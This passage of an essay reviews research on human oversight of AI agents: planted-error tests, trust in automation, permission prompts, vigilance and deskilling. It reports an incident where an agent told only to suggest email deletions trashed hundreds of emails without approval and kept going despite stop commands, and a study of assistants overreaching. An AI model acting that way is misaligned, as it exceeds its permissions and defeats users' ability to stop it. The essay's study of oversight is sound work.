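| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend favors matching autonomy to skill, but the groups at either end are tiny. The beginners' figure amounts to two defects out of twelve. Even the advanced programmers left more than four in ten defects in place.

Participants' recorded actions show where their oversight broke down. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 40 did they look at something relevant to the task's requirements. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they understood what they saw. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example would never reveal this, but charging a customer and refunding the same amount would, because the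 balance should be zero. The hard part was working out what to test, and a log that records only whether someone "ran a check" can't show whether they did that.

Medical experience made no difference to the results of a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but over four blocks the researchers reduced its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Nearly half the sample had no professional experience,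 though, so there were few veterans to compare.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers stayed level throughout, and in the later blocks it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's advice, so some participants must have abandoned correct answers. A planted-error test should therefore include the agent's proposal and its confident explanation, because testing only whether people can do the task themselves would miss this failure of oversight.

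Permission prompts have been tested this way less than code or diagnoses. The nearest case is Yan's experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarise. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

### Cheaper signs of skill

Testing each person with a hundred planted errors is a lot of work. An employer already knows each person's job seniority, which has some connection with skill, but the experts who scored zero in Ma and colleagues' study, and the doctors whose experience made no difference, are reasons not to rely on it for any one person.

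Hours spent with agents look like a worse measure of skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, people who often delegated work to AI tools caught no more defects than people who seldom did. Familiarity with technology may even go with worse oversight. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of marked schoolwork with a plainly wrong total. They told some teachers that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI had. When the grade was too low, the teachers' corrected grades were 22% further from the fair one if they believed an AI had given the original. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. Deference to the AI was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and a school might choose these teachers to check the AI's work.

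The usefulness of self-ratings depends on what people are asked to rate. Ratings of general Python skill correlated modestly with catching defects (0.34). Ratings of confidence in a particular piece of work were nearly useless, because participants gave themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the rated cases where they had missed the defect. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Thoroughness ratings could help an overseer decide when to ask for a second opinion, but they would be a poor basis for choosing between two people.

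People's behaviour may also indicate how well they oversee an agent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues also had them wear eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate monitor, but neither reliably showed who was overseeing well. Time is easy to record but also easy to fake. If the shop promoted people for spending ten minutes on a prompt, people would soon start leaving prompts open that long just to be promoted.

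A quiz on the work itself is probably the best of the low-effort options. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people making decisions with AI advice, covering more than 41,000 judgments in areas such as skin cancer and faked videos. In the five that tested the same people with and without advice, those who did better alone also did much better with the AI. So a quiz that asks people to find the faults in ten migration scripts without an agent's help should at least identify those who could not supervise an agent.

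A quiz on the task would not identify the people who can tell good AI advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Treating these averages as one person's rates gives a d′, a measure of the ability to tell good advice from bad, of only about 0.4, even though many of these people were competent at the task. The shop could still give the quiz first and the planted-error test only to those who pass.

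Berger and colleagues also suggest a way to depend less on this ability. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. This beat ordinary advice by 8 percentage points for the weakest third of participants and by 1.9 for the strongest. The weakest third gained 17 points when the second person was a strong performer, but lost about 1 point when the second person was a weak one. The method therefore still works best if someone has measured who the strong performers are.

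### From one task to another

Granting any permission means assuming that skill carries over between the actions it covers, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, the share of people who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, although all the tasks were short Python functions that might easily fall under one permission. The researchers didn't notice this gap in their pilot, so even people who write planted errors may misjudge how hard those errors are.

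If everyone were equally skilled and each catch were a matter of chance, an overall catch rate of 39% would mean that about 17 people should catch one defect and miss the other, and 16 did. Two defects per person are far too few to show that skill doesn't transfer from one defect to another, and the link with Python proficiency suggests that some of it does. But a shop that tested its overseers on two or three migrations would learn almost nothing about how they would handle the next one.

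Carefulness may not transfer from code review to permission prompts either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some actions, such as running a command or reading a secret key, may never show up in the code a developer reviews, and that people often pay little attention to permission prompts. A strong record in code review is therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone handles permission prompts, and the shop would have to test the two separately.

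Testing a group of overseers on many planted errors of several kinds would show whether the same people do well on each kind, and so how broad a permission can be. If overseers' scores at catching errors in column deletions predict their scores at catching errors in table merges, one permission can cover both tasks. A small company could not run this test alone, because it would need dozens of overseers and hundreds of errors.

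### Gaming the test, and new models

Once a score decides how much people may do, they have a reason to raise it without becoming better overseers. They can warn each other about this month's planted migration or learn to recognize fakes from clues, such as a table name that exists nowhere else in the database. They can also do well on a test that counts only catches by refusing everything, which is another reason to count false alarms. A large and changing set of planted errors helps against warnings and telltale clues, especially if the shop bases the errors on mistakes its own agent has made.

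Some overseers will also ask another AI to check the prompt for them. This is cheating if they do it only when they suspect a test, because the score then won't reflect how well they oversee real migrations. If they will have the same tool on real migrations and use it there too, the score measures the person and the tool together, which is what the shop needs to know.

Honest people also behave differently when they know there are errors to find. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' trial raised their catch rate from 28% to 51%. One said that failing a task had suggested "a trap in the questions". This alertness may not last. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 involved just six people. A one-afternoon test with 20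 faults in 100 migrations will probably measure overseers when they are most suspicious, and they are likely to catch less in ordinary work, where faults are rare. Scattering planted errors through ordinary work, as airports do, gives a more realistic score but takes much longer. At 40 prompts a day, with 3% planted, an overseer would need about four months to see 100 planted errors.

By then the agent may have changed. Baggage screeners rarely face this problem, because a knife looks much the same from year to year. If a new model makes different mistakes, the overseer's d′ may fall even though they have forgotten nothing, and they will still score well on a test built from the old model's mistakes. The shop can't count on overseers to report the change, since few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that their system had stopped working. Before retesting anyone, the shop would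 need to collect mistakes from the new model. The better the model is, the longer that takes, which is also why testing on natural errors is slow.

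## Do people grant only as much autonomy as they can oversee?

Testing an overseer properly can take months, so most teams will let people choose their own settings. This would do little harm if people gave an agent freedom only on work where they could catch its mistakes. The new programmer would send migrations to the specialist, and the specialist would loosen the controls only as far as was safe. Whether people do this depends partly on what makes them trust a machine.

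### How trust in automation forms

Muir and Moray (1996) studied this question in *Trust in automation. Part II*, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the equipment on automatic or control it by hand, and the automation sometimes went wrong. They used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

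Trust explained only part of how much operators used automation. In the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used three automatic controllers. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, cite a later paper by Lee and Moray for the claim that people often do without automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the machine.

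Trust and self-confidence are different from oversight skill, and both could lead a less skilled overseer to grant more autonomy. An overseer's trust can respond only to the failures they notice. If a share *p* of the agent's actions is bad and the overseer recognises a share *s* of those, they see a failure rate of *p* × *s*. Suppose the agent writes 500 migrations and ten are bad. The specialist catches eight of the ten, and the new programmer catches one. The agent therefore looks 98.4% reliable to the specialist and 99.8% reliable to the new programmer. The new programmer is also less confident about writing a migration by hand, so Lee and Moray's rule implies that the new programmer will rely on the agent more.

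There are reasons to doubt this prediction. A customer's complaint may eventually show the new programmer what they missed. The plant's operators chose between using the automation and doing the work themselves, whereas an agent's user often chooses how closely to watch it. A specialist who is sure they can step in might therefore give the agent more freedom.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that failures affect trust more than successes do. It also found signs of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, and of a contrast effect, in which people judge an event against the one before it. In Lee's experiments, a fault affected trust over several trials. An overseer who notices a bad migration will therefore probably be more careful for a while, but this doesn't help someone who approves bad migrations without noticing.

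Successes don't always increase trust. Muir and Moray found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions. They also concluded that operators first take a machine on faith and later judge it by its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

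Some people say they become less vigilant after an AI agent has performed well. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding trial said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times, and 57.0% were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. An agent's record is reasonable to consider, but it doesn't show whether the user can catch the agent's next mistake.

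### A clean record on easy work

Lee and See call trust "specific" when a person attaches it to a particular part or function of a system. The trust of the operators Muir and Moray studied was only partly specific. When they came to distrust one function of a component, they also distrusted its other functions, but not separate components. Specific trust is harder for an agent's user, because the same agent can do easy and hard jobs through the same chat window.

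Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence lab, spent weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small "toy" inbox of unimportant email before trying it on a real inbox in February 2026. According to Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, without taking any action. The agent decided to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of emails to keep. Yue told it to stop several times from a phone, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and ended it. The agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval.

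Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence from weeks of success with the toy inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the instruction to check first worked in the pilot but failed on the real inbox because the inbox was too large. It also mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens a long conversation and can lose the user's earlier instructions.

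If an agent handles 300 emails without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar emails is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). But a small inbox never triggers compaction, so an agent that would lose the instruction in a large inbox performs just as well there as one that would keep it. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, so weeks of success with a small inbox gave Yue no evidence about this risk.

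The shop could make the same mistake with migrations. Forty successful migrations that each add an empty column don't show what the agent will do when it first has to convert old data and delete the originals.

Yue recognised the bad action at once, which many overseers would not have done, but couldn't stop it in time. Yue knew a lot about AI safety but not how this agent behaves in a full inbox. One memorable accident can't show whether people usually give agents more freedom than they can supervise. To learn that, researchers have to look at many people, including those whose agents caused no trouble.

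### How developers say they grant autonomy

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues ran in August and September 2026. They first planned to use Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, but pilot participants found these slow and difficult to interpret. In the final survey, developers used a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) to rate each of 11 activities that they used agents for.

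Testing and documentation got a 4 or 5 from just over half of the developers, security and compliance from 39%, and planning from 34%. People disagreed widely about every activity. For testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision, while 13% let it work independently even on planning. To compare the two kinds of difference, Wu and colleagues modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

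Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities accounted for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). The intervals are far apart, so the developer clearly mattered more than the activity.

The low figure for activities suggests that developers don't agree on which work is too risky to hand over. Wu and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation, that in many products a single permission setting covers everything the agent does in a session or project, whatever the activity. But an activity is a broader category than an action. "Testing" can include both a harmless check and a command that wipes a database, so people may respond to risk in ways that this question didn't measure.

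The 27.6% could reflect skill, if better overseers grant more autonomy in general. It could equally reflect habit, tolerance for risk, an employer's rules or differences in how people use a five-point scale. Skill could also affect the remaining 70.3%. Suppose one developer knows testing well and security badly, another is the reverse, and each gives the agent more freedom where they can check its work. Their average ratings might be identical, and so might the averages for the two activities, so the model would assign the whole pattern to the remainder. Good matching would produce this pattern, since oversight skill depends on the task. But the remainder also includes measurement error, and the survey can't separate that from the effect of skill.

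More worryingly, 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. These types include running destructive commands and changing the live configuration. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

| Developers | Share who often approve some type of action without close review |
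|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Review less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents | 70% |
| Report no such incident or concern | 43% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and other developers is small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspect diffs (displays of exactly what changed in the code) were less likely to approve without scrutiny four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

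People who give an agent more freedom could compensate by examining its requests more closely or adding safeguards. Wu and colleagues looked for both. They compared the autonomy developers granted in each of 11 activities with how they approved each of seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, with modest correlations (0.16 to 0.43). This pattern did not appear for autonomy in documentation and research, where mistakes probably do less harm. Autonomy was not reliably linked to safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard.

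Developers who knew of an incident were more likely to approve agents' actions loosely, which is odd because bad news might be expected to make them more careful. Their odds of loose approval were 2.8 times as high as other developers', even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, the gap could have reflected heavy use, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more by habit. The 65 developers who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types of action more loosely than other developers did.

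Some of these developers may have stopped reading prompts because they watch the agent instead, and 57% said they monitor its output and step in when necessary. Anthropic's usage records also show that experienced users auto-approve more and interrupt more. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A developer watching the output could correct a misunderstanding but would be too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

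Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is the closest they came to admitting that they hand over more than they can check. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approve such code.

The survey also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. Wu and colleagues sorted 175 answers into four categories, with some answers in more than one: more reliable agents (two-thirds of answers), agents that show what they are doing and why (35%), firmer limits (34%), and ways to undo mistakes (19%). All four concern the agent and its controls. No category covered developers' own ability to judge the agent's work, though the wording of the question may have led them to focus on the agent.

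Developers reported all of this themselves, and people often misremember or overstate how carefully they read something. The sample was not random, since Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered too fast. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible if the action is familiar and low-risk. Most importantly, the survey recorded years of programming but did not test anyone's skill. A developer who grants an agent a lot of freedom and skims its prompts could be careless, or a specialist who recognises a bad command at a glance.

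### Rules that send the decision back to the user

Trust and familiarity also affect how much people outside software want to delegate to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work situations. People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. Many were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

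Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people this kind of control in a simulation and recorded how they used it. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading bank transactions to help with a budget, or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

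One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, deciding whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or was forbidden to act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

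| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for differences between actions and their order. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most necessary actions go ahead.

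Overly permissive rules did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 15 ran automatically and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. The clearest example is private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

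In the automated review group, the AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so any that went ahead did so because a person approved them. Participants approved nearly half of these referrals, so the review offered limited protection even though the model recognised every overreaching action.

A strict setting is therefore poor evidence of strict oversight. The new programmer and the specialist might both have the agent set to "ask before every migration", but if the new programmer approves nearly everything, the agent in practice has almost as much freedom as it would on auto-approve.

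Participants did not seem to notice the difference. All three groups gave high ratings of control, and Yan found no reliable difference between the rules group and either of the others. The groups were too small to show that they felt equally in control, but the result suggests that people who set their own rules may feel well protected whether or not they are.

Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone because it was too small. In case these late recruits differed from the rest, Yan repeated the analysis without them, which left 16 people in the rules group. The gap between that group and the one that approved each action was slightly larger than before, at 25.0 points, so the late recruits don't explain the result.

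It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more. They saw a prompt for an overreaching action only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Those most opposed to the action had often chosen "never", which excluded them from the comparison. The groups also differed in several ways at once.

Approving overreach is not always a failure of oversight. In each group, between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have thought it was a good idea. No real money or messages were involved. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulation, when they were asked whether an assistant should do various things automatically, after asking or never. In the rules group, 56 prompts for overreach matched something the participant had answered "never" to, and participants approved 24. They may have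 changed their minds when they saw the details, or stopped paying attention.

Yan's participants could all understand what they were approving, because a lounge pass is a familiar thing. The experiment therefore tested willingness to refuse, which is only part of oversight skill. The new programmer has to be willing to refuse a migration and also able to see what is wrong with it.

### Whether people know how well they are doing

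People might still match an agent's autonomy to their skill if they knew how skilled they were. The evidence on whether they know this is not encouraging, though most of it comes from people using AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent.

Wu and colleagues describe a trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now obsolete, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The developers' misjudgment of their speed is still informative, because they knew their projects well and should have been good judges of how the work was going. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

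People can misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use it for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but people given the choice used it for 47%. The researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. People who underestimate how often they delegate to AI will probably also underestimate how much work they need to check.

Fernandes and colleagues studied the gap between how well people perform with AI and how well they think they perform. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) cites their work as evidence that using AI can make the two diverge, as people accept a single answer without checking it. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), gives a more mixed account, citing a study in which AI tools reduced people's general overconfidence but sometimes made their judgments of their own performance less precise.

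For setting autonomy, it matters more that people's guesses about their own skill distinguish good overseers from poor ones than that the guesses are right on average. Suppose the specialist stops 80% of bad migrations but guesses 95%, while the new programmer stops 10% but guesses 40%. Both are overconfident, but they would still agree on who should approve migrations. If both guessed 45%, their guesses would be exactly right on average, but neither could use them to decide who should approve migrations.

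Dissanayake and colleagues' coding trial is closer to oversight, because participants had to judge an agent's work. Less experienced participants caught fewer of the hidden defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Participants caught more defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence on tasks with a hidden defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Salerno and colleagues also found signs of misplaced confidence. In their survey, 73.0% of software practitioners said they fully understood what their agents do, but nearly half of the 18 people they interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. This comparison is limited because the two groups were different people and answered in different ways. But 62.6% of survey respondents also said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed, which fits poorly with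 full understanding.

Teaching AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and how to use them critically, may help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But the workshop barely changed students' ratings of their own knowledge and self-management, and those ratings predicted neither their behaviour nor their performance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also report a mismatch between self-reported AI literacy and objective measures of it.

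An employer therefore shouldn't give someone a more autonomous agent because they say they understand AI. Even real knowledge of AI may help less than knowledge of the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, catching defects correlated with skill in Python but not with experience using agents. A course on language models might teach the new programmer to be suspicious of an agent, but not what happens to a phone number without a country code.

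### The study nobody seems to have done

These studies suggest that the autonomy people grant is more closely tied to their trust, habits, familiarity with the tools and tolerance for risk than to their oversight skill. Choudhuri and colleagues' survey at Microsoft also suggests this, since years of building software had no detectable effect on whether respondents would make their own sign-off optional. However, the evidence is indirect, and either a weak link between skill and autonomy or a moderate link that nobody has measured could explain it.

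Answering this would require measuring oversight skill and granted autonomy in the same people, on the same kinds of task, and no published study seems to have done so. Dissanayake and colleagues measured skill, but every participant used the same agent, which applied its changes directly to the file. Wu and colleagues asked about autonomy but did not test skill. Yan assigned people to a way of granting permission, so the experiment can't show which way more skilled overseers would choose. Ma and colleagues came fairly close when they noticed that the experts who understood little of their own analysis had been very hands-off, but there were only three such experts.

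The missing study could begin with the settings developers already use at work. For a month, software would record what share of each kind of action the agent takes without asking for approval, and how quickly the developer responds when it does ask. Response times matter because someone can choose "ask" and then approve nearly everything, as Yan's results show. The same developers would then be tested on how well they spot planted errors in each kind of action, counting both the errors they catch and their false alarms.

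Researchers should test whether better overseers give their agents more freedom than other people do, and also whether each person gives an agent more freedom on the tasks they oversee well. The specialist in the shop might show the first pattern but not the second, if they let the agent run freely on both migrations and the tax return.

The study would be large but feasible. If the true correlation between skill and autonomy were a modest 0.3, researchers with a perfect test of skill would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Real tests are imperfect, which lowers the observed correlation. With a reliability of 0.7, it would fall to 0.3 × √0.7, or about 0.25, and researchers would need about 120 people. At the airport where Buser and colleagues studied baggage screeners, reaching that reliability took 125 planted threats per person. If planted errors measure skill about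 as well, the study would need about 15,000 judgments of planted errors for a single kind of action, and more for the comparison within people.

A company that makes a coding agent already has most of the data on how much autonomy users grant, so it would only need to add a test of how well they oversee the agent. If better overseers granted clearly more autonomy, and held back on tasks they oversee badly, an employer would gain little from testing everyone before letting them choose. If oversight skill and autonomy were unrelated, or if worse overseers granted more, supporters of user choice could no longer assume that people know their limits. They could still argue that people are entitled to take risks with their own work.

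If researchers tested people only once and found low oversight skill among those with very autonomous agents, they could not tell whether poor overseers grant too much autonomy or people lose the skill once the agent does the work. To find out, they would have to test people before they give their agents more autonomy and again some months later.

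## Does oversight skill last once the agent works alone?

People licensed to let an agent work alone could lose the skill they need to oversee it. Suppose the shop's specialist passes every test and may now let the agent run reversible migrations without asking. The specialist stops writing migrations, approves very few, and watches a log in which almost everything is fine. After a year, the specialist may be much worse at the job than when they passed the test.

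*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who thought human operators unreliable automated the routine work, then relied on those operators to monitor the controls and take over when the controls failed. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by that point, so the operator needs more skill than routine work requires.

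Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would not get to learn by running plants by hand, as the first operators of automated plants had. People remember what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. At the shop, the specialist has fifteen years of hands-on experience, while the new programmer may never write many migrations.

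Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up on what a process is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. An overseer whose agent stops for help after two hours of unattended work has not had that time.

Oversight can weaken in two ways, which need different remedies. People's attention can lapse while they are monitoring, even if they know the work as well as ever. They can also forget the work, or never learn it, even if they stay alert.

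### Attention and rare errors

Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An AI agent's overseer can presumably click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

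People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that found the same effect in specialists, who missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

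Part of the reason may be that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also describe a consistent finding that rarity mainly raises the criterion, which is how much evidence searchers want before they report a target, and has little effect on sensitivity, which is their ability to tell when a target is present.

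A more reliable agent can therefore lower its overseer's hit rate, even if the overseer's skill doesn't change. In the earlier invented example, 1% of actions are bad and the specialist stops 80% of them, with a d′ of 2.5 and a *c* of 0.40. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, the earlier formula raises the best criterion by ln(999 ÷ 99) ÷ 2.5, or about 0.9. If the specialist's criterion rises by the same amount and d′ stays at 2.5, *c* becomes about 1.3 and the hit rate falls to just under half.

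| Per 10,000 actions (invented figures) | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 100 | 10 |
| Bad actions the specialist stops | 80 | about 5 |
| Bad actions that get through | 20 | about 5 |

The shop is safer with the new agent, so the prevalence effect is not a reason to prefer a worse one. But a licence that the specialist earned with the old agent now greatly overstates how much protection the specialist provides. It is partly sensible for the specialist to refuse less readily, since refusing as readily as before would mean many false alarms for each real mistake caught. This becomes dangerous if the few remaining mistakes are the most destructive ones and the specialist responds only to their rarity.

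A particular kind of mistake can be much rarer than mistakes in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent that is wrong once in a hundred migrations may make dozens of different kinds of mistake, and its overseer may have seen most of them once or never.

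These figures may exaggerate the effect on people who oversee agents. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there seems to teach people to expect nothing. Overseers seldom learn right away whether they judged a prompt correctly, so the effect on them might be smaller. However, mammographers seldom get immediate feedback either, and they still missed far more cancers in routine work.

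### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the exam. Budzyń and colleagues looked at exams done without this software at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before it came into routine use with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

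The 19 doctors, all experienced, did 1,443 of these unassisted examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study wasn't randomized, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a slightly different measure from the Polish study's.

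| Examinations without AI | Growths found before using AI | Growths found after using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the inexperienced doctors' gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and examinations. The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence than the Polish study because it was longer and planned in advance. But it can't rule out a substantial loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish hospitals were also still using the software for other patients, and doctors who expect to have it back soon may look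 less carefully than those who know it has gone.

Both groups of doctors held the camera and looked at every image themselves, even with the software on, but an agent's overseer may do none of the underlying work. Colonoscopy is therefore a fairly mild test of Bainbridge's argument, and finding no loss of skill there is only modest reassurance about the specialist.

The greater danger for new programmers is never acquiring the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them all. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the assisted group averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

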